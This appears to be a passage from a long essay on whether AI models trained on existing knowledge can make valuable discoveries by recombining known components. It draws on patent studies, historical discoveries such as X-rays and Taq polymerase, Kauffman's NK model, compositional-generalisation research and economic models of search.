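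*What Is the Price of Spanning Domain Boundaries?* compared market value and technological impact for more than 1.5 million patents owned by firms. Distant combinations were strongly associated with long-term impact outside their own field, but they added less to a patent's market value than local combinations did. The paper's two suggested explanations are that distant combinations are harder to evaluate and that firms find it harder to capture their benefits.

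If investors fail to recognise good distant combinations, market value understates what these inventions will earn. If rivals capture the benefits instead, investors may be right about the owner's profits, and the share price may understate only the inventions' social value.

Investors seem to recognize the value of at least some knowledge from outside industry. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (2024) found that patents building directly on scientific publications were worth 5.0% to 18.3% more on the stock market than other patents from the same firm.

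Even the citation benefit of unusual combinations is disputed. Gregory Nemet and Evan Johnson (2012), in *Do Important Inventions Benefit from Knowledge Originating in Other Technological Domains?*, found that knowledge from distant fields contributed less to a patent's later citations than knowledge from nearby fields. They counted citations from all fields, which may be one reason for the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues' highly novel papers had a clear citation advantage only in other fields.

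There is better evidence that smaller departures from the familiar are valuable. *Capturing Values at the Boundaries* (2023) mapped inventions by how they relate to established areas of technology and found that those at the edges of these areas were more likely to capture market value. Thomas Edison's patents tended to be at these edges, while most of Nikola Tesla's were elsewhere. This resembles Kim and colleagues' result for citations, although being at the edge of an area is not quite the same as adding one unusual pair.

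Evidence beyond citations gives some support to the finding that results vary more for unusual inventions. Novel drugs are less likely to win approval, but their patents are more valuable, and patents on drugs with new chemical groups are worth even more. Value is unequally distributed by every measure, though much more so in money than in citations.

None of these studies directly measures social value. The Hall of Fame comes closest, because its criteria include an invention's benefit to the public, but it leaves out discoveries that nobody patented, such as X-rays.

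The disagreement between measures is a problem for the third premise of the argument about AI, that a model can learn from past results how valuable an untried combination would be. A model trained on share prices would tend to give higher ratings to local combinations, while one trained on long-term impact in other fields would tend to give higher ratings to distant ones. Even if each predicted its own measure accurately, the two could recommend different inventions.

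## New instruments and phenomena as sources of new components

X-rays, which the Hall of Fame data leave out, illustrate the strongest objection to the sufficiency claim. In 1894 nobody knew they existed, so a model trained on everything physicists had written by then could not have combined them with anything. If many valuable discoveries depend on facts that nobody has yet observed, even the best search through combinations of existing knowledge will miss those discoveries.

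### Three observations

By 1895 physicists had been passing electric currents through nearly empty glass tubes for decades. They knew this produced cathode rays, which made certain materials glow but travelled only a few centimetres through air. That November, Roentgen covered a tube with black cardboard and noticed that a coated screen well beyond that range was glowing. He spent the next few weeks finding out what the new rays could pass through.

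James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, allowed for waves much shorter than those of visible light. But physicists couldn't tell from it that their cathode-ray tubes were giving off such waves, and in 1895 they still disagreed about what cathode rays were. Roentgen discovered that the new rays existed, found a way to make them, and showed that they pass through flesh more easily than bone. Two men in Philadelphia had accidentally made an X-ray photograph in 1890, but they recognised it as one only after Roentgen's announcement.

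The cosmic microwave background is a weaker case for the objection. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, using an antenna that Bell Labs had built for satellite communication, found faint radio noise coming from every direction, equivalent to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted such radiation in 1948, as heat left over from a hot early universe, at about 5 degrees. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, notes that Penzias and Wilson didn't use the theory, and that scientists hadn't taken it very seriously before their result.

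In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar calculated from starlight that molecules of cyanogen gas in space were at about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. In a 1950 book review, Fred Hoyle compared this with the temperature predicted for the radiation, but nobody searched for the radiation as a result. A machine with access to this literature in 1960 could have made the same comparison and recommended a direct test. The comparison could not have settled whether the radiation existed, because collisions between particles might also have warmed the gas, and a rival theory of the universe implied no such radiation.

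The third case is the heat-stable enzyme that made the polymerase chain reaction practical. It survives the heating to about 95°C in each cycle, so laboratory workers can set a machine for 30 cycles and leave it to run, according to the website Bitesize Bio. The enzyme comes from *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that Thomas Brock and Hudson Freeze found in a hot spring in Yellowstone National Park in the 1960s.

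Once the bacterium was shown to grow at 70°C, biologists could infer that it had an enzyme able to copy DNA at that temperature, since it has to copy its own. They could not safely infer, without testing, that the enzyme would survive repeated heating to 95°C, which is hotter than the bacterium itself can stand.

But by 1983, when Mullis had his idea, the bacterium and the enzyme were in the scientific literature. The enzyme had been a new component when biochemists first described it, and using it in the polymerase chain reaction was a recombination. A model trained on the literature of 1983 could have suggested that use, but one trained on the literature of 1960 could not. Whether the sufficiency claim is true of a discovery can therefore depend on the date.

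### How often the observation comes first

Schindler, a philosopher of science, counted how often physicists observe something before they have a theory of it. He identified 71 achievements honoured by the 53 Nobel Prizes in Physics from 1972 to 2024. Of these, 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property, such as a particle or a planet orbiting another star. Most of the rest were instruments and methods (27) or general contributions to theory (10). For each of the 33 discoveries, he recorded when somebody first observed it and when somebody first described it at least partly correctly.

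The observation came first in 19 cases, and the Nobel Foundation's documents describe all 19 as surprising. The prediction came first in 14 cases, and the documents describe 13 of those as expected.

The count of 19 somewhat overstates how many discoveries nobody could have inferred. It includes the microwave background and two other cases in which a relevant theory existed but didn't guide the experimenters. One is the 1968 evidence for quarks, which fitted a prediction James Bjorken had made the year before. The other is the first planet found around a Sun-like star, although nobody had expected a Jupiter-sized planet so close to its star. Moving all three to the predicted group would leave 16 of 33, just under half.

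Some of those 16 would have been very hard to infer. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and took 46 years to explain it, so probably no one could have predicted it without the data. Schindler also notes that the superconductors Bednorz and Müller discovered in 1986 still have no fully adequate explanation. Chemists had already made and recorded materials of this kind but had not tested them for superconductivity.

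The 14 predicted discoveries are not clear successes for inference either. Half took 38 years or more to get from prediction to observation. The Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 as part of an explanation of why other particles have mass, took almost 50. Nobel Prizes also go only to predictions that come true. Physicists have predicted magnetic monopoles (particles with a single magnetic pole) and the decay of the proton, but nobody has convincingly observed either. Someone who read only the theories would have had trouble telling these predictions from the successful ones.

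Schindler's sample covers only physics, where theories are unusually precise. The share of discoveries that had been predicted may well be lower in biology and medicine.

### How many phenomena remain unseen

A record of past discoveries does not directly show how many phenomena remain undiscovered. In *Cosmic Discovery* (1981), the astronomer Martin Harwit tried to estimate this number for astronomy and linked the discovery of new phenomena to new instruments. Much of the technology behind these instruments came from outside astronomy, often from the military.

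*The Exploration of the Unknown*, an article on radio astronomy, describes two ways he made the estimate. In one, he treated what an instrument can detect as a region in a space of possible observations, with dimensions such as wavelength, image sharpness and speed of response, and then estimated how much of that space astronomers had already covered.

His other method used rediscoveries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of instrument has revealed 25 phenomena and a very different kind has revealed 12, with 3 on both lists. The second kind has found 3 of the first kind's 25, or 12%. If it has also found 12% of all the phenomena there are, the total is

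25 × 12 ÷ 3 = 100.

Astronomers would then have seen 25 + 12 − 3 = 34 of them. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

Harwit estimated that astronomers had discovered perhaps 30% to 40% of the major phenomena that light, cosmic rays, neutrinos and other signals will eventually reveal.

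The estimate is rough because it depends on a small overlap. If the invented lists had shared 6 phenomena instead of 3, the total would have been 50, and astronomers would have seen 62% of it. The method also assumes that the two kinds of instrument find things independently. If both detect bright objects easily, their lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimated total will be too low. An astronomer who divides exploding stars into six phenomena will also get a different total from one who counts them as one. Finally, we can infer little about the value of the unseen phenomena from their number.

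There is other evidence that astronomers are poor at predicting what new instruments will show. In another article, *The exploration of the unknown* (2009), Kellermann writes that the designers of big telescopes have traditionally failed to predict what their telescopes would become known for. Radio astronomy began when Karl Jansky, a Bell Labs engineer looking for the source of interference on radio telephone links, found that some of it came from space. According to *Pathway to the Square Kilometre Array* (2013), radio astronomers had no accepted theories to explain their early discoveries when they made them.

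### Instruments as drivers of science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in the 1980s that instruments often come first and theories follow. Galileo, for example, improved a device that Dutch spectacle makers had made from two lenses, pointed it at the sky, and found moons around Jupiter that nobody had suspected. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg compared instruments to the machinery in a factory. What a laboratory can produce depends on its equipment, much of which comes from industry or other sciences. Jansky, Penzias and Wilson fit his account well, since they all worked for a telephone company.

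Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tested this idea on a much larger scale. For *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024), he assembled 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the greatest scientists or discoveries. He used the main publication on each discovery to code how the scientists had made it.

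| Feature of the study | Share of the 761 discoveries |
|---|---|
| Used observation | 94% |
| Tested a hypothesis | 81% |
| Ran an experiment | 75% |
| Used statistical methods | 62% |
| Used a sophisticated method or instrument | 100% |

The last row gives Price and Rosenberg less support than it appears to, because Krauss's category includes mathematics. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes and the Nash equilibrium in game theory both qualify, although neither came from an instrument or an observation. It is hard to imagine a modern discovery that falls outside a category that includes both particle accelerators and algebra. The 94% is more informative, because it means that only about one discovery in seventeen involved no observation. However, it includes observations that confirmed a prediction as well as unexpected ones.

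A later study, *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026), classifies 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries (28%) as new methods or tools. It counts a discovery as relying on a new tool if scientists had recently developed the tool and were applying it to the problem for the first time. According to the publisher's description of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, most discoveries now come within a few years of the tool they needed. Krauss (2025) also traced the origins of more than 350 scientific fields to new methods and tools.

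These studies show that new tools and major discoveries often occur together. But like histories of inventions, they start from successes, so they can't show how often a new tool leads to nothing important. Krauss acknowledges that we only see published methods.

The word "recently" also leaves room for judgment. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss says that discoveries credited to luck come from the first use of a powerful new tool, such as the discharge tube that revealed X-rays. Roentgen's equipment included recent improvements, but physicists had been using tubes of this general kind since the 1850s.

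Krauss found that scientists reported a lucky moment in only about one in six major discoveries, while Schindler found that more than half of the physics discoveries in his sample were surprising. Both findings can be true because a planned experiment can have a surprising result without any luck. Krauss's sample also includes many new methods and theories, which nobody finds by accident the way Roentgen found X-rays.

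Krauss also argues that other researchers with the same tools could have made the same discoveries. This is very plausible for X-rays, since so many laboratories were running suitable tubes that someone was bound to notice the rays eventually. But no one could have worked out the result from the existing literature, so a discovery can be almost inevitable and still be impossible to infer.

### A new instrument is not the same as an unpredictable result

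Whether a discovery needed a new instrument is a poor guide to whether anyone could have inferred it.

| Discovery | Was the instrument new? | What scientists could have inferred |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1895 | Mostly not | That very short waves were possible |
| Penicillin, 1928 | No | That some moulds hold back bacteria, but not what this one could do |
| Microwave background, 1965 | Partly; the receiver was unusually quiet | That it existed, if the universe began hot |
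| Superconductivity above 30 kelvin, 1986 | No | Very little; many physicists doubted that it was possible |
| Higgs boson, 2012 | Yes | That it probably existed, but not its exact mass |
| Gravitational waves, 2015 | Yes | That they existed, but not which collision would produce the first signal |

In these six cases, the discoveries that needed the newest equipment were the ones scientists had predicted best, partly because governments rarely spend billions on an instrument unless a theory gives them a reason to. The least predictable discoveries came from ordinary equipment. Six hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that Krauss's coding and the sufficiency claim concern different things, because whether a discovery needed a new instrument doesn't determine whether it was predictable.

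A fairer test would give experts, or a model, only the documents that existed before a discovery and ask them to estimate the probability of each possible result. The discovery was inferable if they gave a high probability to the actual result and low probabilities to results that never appeared. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

### Instruments are recombinations too

Defenders of the recombination view can reasonably reply that inventors make instruments by combining existing parts. If so, the new phenomena that instruments reveal are also indirect products of recombination.

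Much of Krauss's own evidence supports the first part of this reply. Three of the four common ways he lists to develop a method start from existing methods, by extending one, combining several, or borrowing one from another field. He also studied ten tools that scientists had used most often in Nobel-winning discoveries, and estimates that six of them cost under $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Equipment this cheap was probably built from parts that already existed. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 today. Max von Laue discovered X-ray diffraction, the method that later revealed the structure of DNA, with an X-ray tube, a small crystal and a photographic plate.

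Krauss proposes a kind of periodic table of methods, in which researchers could look for pairs that nobody has tried, such as chromatography with machine learning. This applies the recombination view to tools. It has the same weakness as Romer's count of mixtures, because we can't work out how many pairs are useful from the number that are possible.

An instrument's parts can also include earlier discoveries. Von Laue had an X-ray tube in 1912 only because Roentgen had noticed a glowing screen in 1895. The electron microscope similarly depended on the discovery of electrons and the knowledge that magnetic fields can focus them. Arthur's account allows for this because it counts newly captured phenomena among the building blocks. But if discoveries are among the parts, tracing a phenomenon back to an instrument, and the instrument back to its parts, often leads to another observation. Krauss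 found that scientists used X-ray diffraction in at least 10% of the major discoveries in his sample, or at least 76 discoveries. All of these depended on the existence of X-rays, which nobody knew about before 1895.

The more serious problem with the reply is that designing an instrument isn't enough to know what it will show, because that also depends on what it is pointed at. Someone who understood lenses could have worked out how much a telescope would magnify, but not that Jupiter has moons. Likewise, after 1912 crystallographers understood how a crystal's structure determines its X-ray pattern, but they still had to make an X-ray image of DNA to see its pattern because they didn't know its structure.

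Gravitational waves illustrate the same difference in a case where theory was strong. LIGO, the observatory that first detected them, combines lasers, mirrors and evacuated tubes, all of which existed long before. It can measure a change in length of about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Einstein's theory predicted the waves, and physicists had calculated the signal from two colliding black holes in detail. But they did not know how often such collisions happen, and the first one detected involved heavier black holes than many had expected.

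Better reasoning can narrow the range of likely results. Hoyle's comparison of McKellar's cyanogen measurements with the predicted background might have done so if other scientists had followed it up. But the existing evidence limits how much reasoning can narrow that range. If the evidence makes two instrument readings equally likely, even a perfect reasoner has a 50% chance of guessing wrong until someone runs the instrument.

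The reply therefore shows that recombining existing components is enough to account for new instruments, at least when their parts are already known, but it does not show this for the phenomena the instruments reveal.

### Systems with and without access to experiments

In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, a philosopher of science argues that AI models don't learn directly from the real world, because people have to tell them what it is like. This fairly describes a system that can only read. Such a system could not have discovered X-rays in 1894, or learned in 1960 that an enzyme from a bacterium not yet discovered can survive near-boiling water.

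It could still look for old measurements that fit a neglected prediction, as with the microwave background, or for a known substance that solves a new problem, as with the heat-stable enzyme. It could also design instruments. It would have plenty of text to learn from, since the share of natural-science papers devoted to methods rose from 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, according to *The rise of methods-driven science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026). *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (2026), a review of Krauss's book in Nature, suggests that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science. That is plausible, but somebody else would have to build and run the instruments.

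A system that can order experiments avoids the simplest form of the objection, since it can add new components to its own knowledge. A program that could have samples collected from hot springs and tested at 95°C might have found the enzyme even if no human had described it. But its success would not support the argument that AI models trained on existing knowledge can reach most valuable discoveries, because the new knowledge would come from the experiments.

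Experiments also reintroduce the cost at the centre of Weitzman's growth model. Reading and calculating may become very cheap, but a sample still takes time to grow and a telescope can only point in one direction at a time. *Big and Small* (2010) plots ten Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy against the size of the instrument or research group behind them, and finds that large facilities have become more important over time. Its scale is subjective and ten discoveries are very few, but particle accelerators have also become more expensive since Lawrence's $25 prototype. In fields like these, even an AI system that chose experiments perfectly could not run them until someone funded them.

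The system would also need to detect results it wasn't looking for. If it ordered only the experiments its model rated as promising, it would tend to favour those suggested by existing knowledge. An automated laboratory also records only what its designers have told it to record. Roentgen was checking whether the cardboard kept in the light from his tube when he saw the glow of a screen that was not part of that check. Fleming's mould got into his dish by accident, and a program that discarded contaminated dishes would have thrown it away.

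## Why knowing the components does not settle the value of a combination

By 1983 the heat-stable enzyme and the other components of the modern polymerase chain reaction were already in the scientific literature. If most valuable discoveries are like this, the first two premises of the argument in the opening section are true. But a model still has to learn to predict the value of an untried combination (premise 3), and its predictions have to stay reliable for the combinations that matter (premise 4). Premise 4 was based on the claim that a new combination of familiar components is not out-of-distribution. That is true of some combinations, but not when the components affect one another in ways the training data don't cover.

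### Writing, proposing and predicting

Being able to write down a combination is a very weak ability. A language model builds text from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments, and at each step it gives every one of them some probability, however small. It can therefore write any combination that words can describe, but so can a program that picks words at random. People also describe inventions long before anyone can make them work. According to *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* in MIT Sloan Management Review, Lord Kelvin published the basic idea of inkjet printing in 1867, more than a century before Hewlett-Packard sold a reliable inkjet printer.

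A model that is likely to propose a particular combination is more useful than one that merely can. If a model proposes it once in a million attempts, someone has to run about a million attempts to get it and then pick it out from the others. A well-chosen question can raise the odds a great deal. But Shi and Evans's results suggest that a model's most probable proposals may not be its best ones.

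The argument about AI depends mainly on being able to predict which combinations will work. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is good, and that a model approves 90% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it will approve an average of 0.9 good ones and about 500 bad ones. Testing every approved proposal would therefore take about 560 tests per success. That is far fewer than the 10,000 needed without the model, but nearly all the approved proposals still fail.

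When tests are cheap and clear, inventors can make up for poor predictions by trying many combinations. Thomas Edison's laboratory tried about 1,000 combinations of filament, vacuum, voltage and bulb shape, and timed how long each bulb stayed lit. An MIT Sloan Management Review article contrasts this with drug companies that test huge numbers of compounds on simple cells. Those tests poorly predict a drug's effect in patients, so companies often don't learn that a drug has failed until expensive clinical trials. Premises 3 and 4 therefore matter most where testing is slow or costly.

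### Two parts that are useless alone

*Interdependence* is the degree to which a component's contribution depends on which other components are present. Epoxy glue, for example, comes as a resin and a hardener, and neither sets without the other. The strengths in this table are invented.

| Resin | Hardener | Bond strength | Prediction from single parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
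| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 0 |

We can write the strength as

*a* + *bR* + *cH* + *dRH*,

where *R* and *H* are 1 if the resin or hardener is present and 0 if it is not. The first three rows imply that *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero. They reveal nothing about *d*, because *RH* is zero in each of them. A million more measurements of resin alone would not help, and might make a model more confident that resin is useless. The opposite mistake is also possible. Bleach and ammonia are both good cleaners, but together they give off toxic gas.

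A chemist who knows how the hardener's molecules link the resin's into a network could predict the fourth row without having seen it. Data on single parts mislead only a learner who doesn't know how the parts react with each other.

### Kauffman's NK model

Stuart Kauffman, the biologist who proposed the adjacent possible, also devised a general model of interdependence. *N* is the number of components, and *K* is the number of other components that affect each one's contribution. In the simplest version, every component has two states, such as present and absent, and the value of a combination is the average of the *N* contributions. Each contribution depends on the component's own state and the states of *K* others, so the model assigns it a random value for each of the 2^(*K*+1) possible arrangements of those states. The epoxy example has two components that affect each other, so *N* is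 2 and *K* is 1.

With 20 components there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and how much a learner can infer about them depends on *K*.

| *K* | Numbers that determine all the values | Contributions altered by changing one component (average) | Correlation between combinations that differ in one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 80 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.70 |
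| 10 | 40,960 | 11 | 0.45 |
| 19 | About 21 million | 20 | 0 |

If *K* is 0, an inventor can find the best combination by improving one component at a time. If *K* is 19, changing any component redraws every component's contribution, so knowing the value of one combination does not help predict the value of any other, as in Jones's growth model.

Step-by-step improvement also fails when *K* is 19. An inventor who accepts only improvements will stop at a local peak, which is a combination that no single change improves. A combination has a 1 in 21 chance of being a local peak, because it must be better than all 20 of its neighbours, so there are about 50,000 local peaks.

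When *K* has an intermediate value such as 5, only 1,280 numbers determine more than a million values, so a model could in principle learn them from a few thousand examples. But it would first have to work out which five others affect each component, and there are 11,628 possible sets of five for each.

Real components obey physical and chemical laws, so someone may be able to predict an interaction that the basic model treats as random. *K* also depends on how finely we divide a technology into components. If we count resin and hardener together as one component, "epoxy", the record no longer includes their interdependence.

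### Interdependence in patents

Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson applied Kauffman's model to inventions in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001). They could not observe how the parts of each invention affected one another, so they inferred it from the patent record. For each technology code, they divided the number of other codes it had appeared with by the number of earlier patents with that code. A high result suggests that the code combines easily. They calculated a patent's interdependence by dividing the number of its codes by the sum of those codes' results.

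Suppose one code appears on 100 patents alongside 50 different codes, a ratio of 0.5, and another appears on 100 patents alongside only 10, a ratio of 0.1. A patent with both codes has an interdependence of 2/0.6, or about 3.3. A patent with two codes like the first would have an interdependence of 2, and one with two codes like the second would have an interdependence of 10.

Fleming and Sorenson found that patents with a moderate level of interdependence received the most later citations. This fits the idea that interactions between parts offer larger gains until there are too many for inventors to handle. But the measure is indirect, since a patent code may have few partners only because nobody has tried others. The most interdependent patents may also be the rare successes of a very risky search. *Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability* found a similar rise and fall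 in firms' profits using more than 1.93 million patents, but its measure was also based on how often inventors used pieces of knowledge together.

Fleming and Sorenson's later study, *Science as a map in technological search* (2004), argued that scientific knowledge changes how inventors search by leading them more directly to useful combinations, ruling out dead ends and giving them a reason to continue after failures. Their patent data supported the prediction that science helps most when components are highly interdependent. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that inventions from this kind of search had about twice the "import", measured by citations, of inventions that combined largely independent parts. That figure is an average for successful patents, so it leaves out the cost of scientific work that led nowhere.

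In inkjet printing, for example, the chemistry of the ink, the layout of the tiny heaters and the shape of the electrical pulse all affect one another. IBM, Xerox, Sperry Rand and Stanford University each spent millions of dollars on the technology and got fragile, unreliable products. After John Vaught, a technician at Hewlett-Packard, made a first breakthrough, his colleagues read physics journals on how bubbles form in superheated liquids. But they had to develop their own simulations to learn how bubbles form in ink at extremely high temperatures.

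Engineers at Lord Corporation, which makes dampers, had struggled with fluids that thicken in an electric field. Dave Carlson, an engineer there, then calculated that the technology would be impractical even at its best, and the company switched to fluids that respond to a magnetic field.

These cases support premise 3. If the training data include the science that governs an interaction, a model might predict the result without having seen the combination. Carlson's calculation similarly used general knowledge to reject a whole group of designs. The inkjet case offers weaker support because the published science gave the engineers only part of what they needed.

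### New arrangements of familiar parts

*Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle new arrangements of familiar parts correctly. Someone who knows the word "hedgehog" only from sentences such as "the hedgehog slept" can also understand "the girl saw the hedgehog". *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that neural networks often made mistakes when the word was an object if it had appeared only as a subject in their training data.

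The same paper finds consistent evidence that networks represent information in separable parts, which makes such mistakes puzzling. It suggests that a network may form these separable representations only for the combinations it has encountered. If so, finding familiar components inside a model would not show that the model can recombine them reliably.

*CompoST* (2025) reviews several tests of this ability and concludes that the difficulty is consistent across types of network, including large language models. But its evidence includes tests of BERT, a 2018 model that is tiny by current standards. Such results show that networks can fail this way but are a poor guide to how often the newest ones do. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) calls the overall record mixed and notes that these tests are out-of-distribution by design. The test examples differ from the training examples in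 ways that would be trivial for a system that had learned the rules.

A successful result can also be hard to interpret. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own small invented language. It saw examples of words that stood for colours or operations, such as repeating something three times, and then had to interpret new phrases. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) re-examined 200 validation tasks and found that, ignoring labels and colours, 179 of them used a set of operations that had already occurred in training. The network may have remembered patterns instead of combining rules. On the three hardest tasks, it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the questions correctly.

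*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled the training data more closely, training networks to recognise images with combinations of features, such as shapes and colours, while withholding some combinations. Accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on the unseen combinations. With the size of the dataset held fixed, networks did better when each feature had more possible values. But training in that comparison omitted only one pairing for each value, so the networks with more values had also seen a larger share of the possible combinations, which may explain part of the improvement.

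The same study proved that if a network represents each image as a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, it needs only two combinations per value for perfect results. With ten shapes and ten colours, for example, 20 suitably chosen combinations would be enough to get the other 80 right. This resembles Kauffman's model with *K* at 0, where contributions add up.

Built-in rules can also help AI systems handle new cases. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes systems combining neural networks with explicit logic that learned to add short numbers and then added longer ones, or learned to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fewer disks and then solved it with more. It adds that the benefit depends on whether the rules still hold in the new setting. The rules of arithmetic always do, but an engineer's rule about liquids may fail for superheated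 ink.

A system with perfect compositional generalisation could understand any new phrase from its words and grammar, but it could not determine the value of the combination described from that understanding alone. Anyone who knows the words "purple" and "triangle" can recognise a purple triangle. Someone who understands "resin mixed with hardener" equally well may not know whether the mixture sticks, because that depends on chemistry that the phrase doesn't describe.

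### Every new combination can count as extrapolation

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) disputed the idea that successful models work by interpolating, or filling gaps between known examples. They defined interpolation using the *convex hull* of the training data, which for points on a flat sheet is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. They argued that when each example consists of more than 100 numbers, a new one almost never falls inside the hull. Their argument challenges one possible defence of premise 4, which is that models are reliable when they interpolate and that recombination is interpolation.

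*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and noted that generalising from complex data requires extrapolation even when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones.

If we record each component as 1 or 0, every combination is a corner of a cube with as many dimensions as there are components. No corner lies in the convex hull of the others, so a model trained on all but one of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 components would still be extrapolating when it predicted the value of the last one. That prediction is easy if *K* is 0 and impossible if *K* is 19, so we cannot use this definition of extrapolation to determine which recombinations a model will get right.

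Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that one should look instead at a network's internal description of its data. He compressed the activity in the last layer before the output and found that it needed only a few dimensions, and fewer in better models. In that space, most test examples did lie inside the hull. But he concluded that being inside the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion. For the epoxy, it matters more whether the model has learned to group this pair with other substances that react the same way.

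### Scoring designs unlike the data

*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes how the problem arises in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a designer may want a new sequence, a new structure or a property that no known protein has, such as a higher reaction rate. The paper concentrates on new properties, which a program has to find by searching away from its training data, where its predictions are least trustworthy.

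They call one form of this problem *feedback covariate shift*. The program chooses new designs using predictions it learned from the old data, so the designs it has to judge depend on its errors. Suppose a program scores a million equally good designs and its errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be nearly 4.9 too high on average, because the search picks the design with the largest upward error.

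A common correction gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new designs, but the model then effectively learns from fewer examples. If 10 of 1,000 measured proteins have a weight of 90 each and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the usual formula, (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights), gives an effective sample of only about 12. Also, nobody knows which new designs the examples should resemble until the model has been trained and the search has begun.

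Estimating the model's uncertainty helps only somewhat. Some methods can guarantee that their ranges contain the true value in, say, 90% of cases, but Fannjiang and Listgarten explain that this rate is an average over many designs and data sets. The guarantee doesn't apply to any individual protein, so it is more useful for choosing a search method than for choosing a design.

Proteins nevertheless offer some of the best support for premise 4. Evidence suggests that most of a protein's properties depend mainly on the separate effects of its amino acids, and that interactions among several at once are relatively rare. A protein with 100 positions has 1,900 possible single changes but nearly 1.8 million double changes. No laboratory could measure enough of the double changes by hand if most had surprising effects. But if only a few do, a model built on that assumption can learn a lot from far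 less data and stay accurate for proteins less similar to those in the data.

The amount of novelty also matters. In 2023, Fannjiang and Listgarten thought machine learning might already be close to providing reliable designs for modest improvements, but that it was much harder to design a protein that catalyses a totally new kind of reaction. They also wrote that problems from shifts in the data disappear to the extent that a model captures the true causes of a property. In practice nobody has a complete causal model, but a partial one can still help.

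### When a recombination is in-distribution

Whether a new combination is in-distribution therefore depends on how its components interact and on what the model has learned about such interactions.

| How the components interact | What reliable prediction needs |
|---|---|
| Their effects add up | A few recorded combinations for each component |
| A few pairs interact | Records of those pairs or of pairs that behave alike |
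| Many interact through a known mechanism | An accurate account of the mechanism that still holds in the new case |
| Many interact through an unknown mechanism | Records of almost the same combination |

In the first three rows, a new combination can be in-distribution even if nobody has tried it. Using the heat-stable enzyme in the polymerase chain reaction was close to the first row, because the enzyme did the same job as the one it replaced and differed mainly in surviving the heat. A new combination in the last row is out-of-distribution no matter how familiar its components are. The superconductors of 1986 belong in that row because physicists had no theory they could use to predict them.

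The records must also include failures, which published results often leave out. If every mixture of resin and hardener in the training data made a good glue, a model that predicted success for any mixture would fit the data perfectly.

Premise 4 is therefore true of some recombinations and false of others, and it is probably false more often for the most valuable ones. Fleming and Sorenson's work suggests that large advances often come from interdependent parts. A breakthrough may also perform better than anything in the training data, and some models, such as those that average the most similar past examples, can never predict a value above the best on record. A model that adds up separate improvements can, but it does so accurately only if the improvements still add up when combined.

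## Economic models of discovery with AI prediction

AI can predict the value of untried combinations better in some fields than in others, but economists who model its effect on research have to assume how well it predicts. Several of their models also include a measure of how far a discovery is from what people already know. In each model, one assumption largely determines whether AI helps people reach distant discoveries, and researchers could check most of these assumptions against data.

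### Better prediction as a wider search

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2018) treats AI as a way to predict which combinations are worth trying. In its model, the world contains *A* ideas, and each researcher has access to *A*^φ of them, where φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher has access to 10 ideas when there are 100 in total (10%), but only 100 when there are 10,000 (1%).

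Like the ingredients in Jones's model, these ideas can form *Z* = 2^(*A*^φ) combinations. The number of discoveries in each period is

β × *L*^λ × (*Z*^θ − 1)/θ.

*L* is the number of researchers and β sets their general productivity. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. The most important parameter, θ, is also between 0 and 1 and represents how well researchers can search. If θ is 1, discoveries rise in proportion to the number of possible combinations. As θ approaches 0, the last part of the formula approaches ln *Z*, or about 0.69 × *A*^φ, so discoveries rise only in proportion to the number of ideas a researcher can use. Agrawal and colleagues compare this case to an inventor who changes one component at a time.

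AI can raise either φ or θ. BenchSci raises φ by giving researchers access to more existing knowledge, since it finds reports on laboratory compounds scattered through millions of papers. Atomwise raises θ by predicting which molecules might make good drugs. This table applies the formula with *A* at 100, *L* at 50, β at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples.

| θ | Discoveries if each researcher can use 10 ideas (φ = 0.5) | Discoveries if each can use about 16 (φ = 0.6) |
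|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 28.3 |

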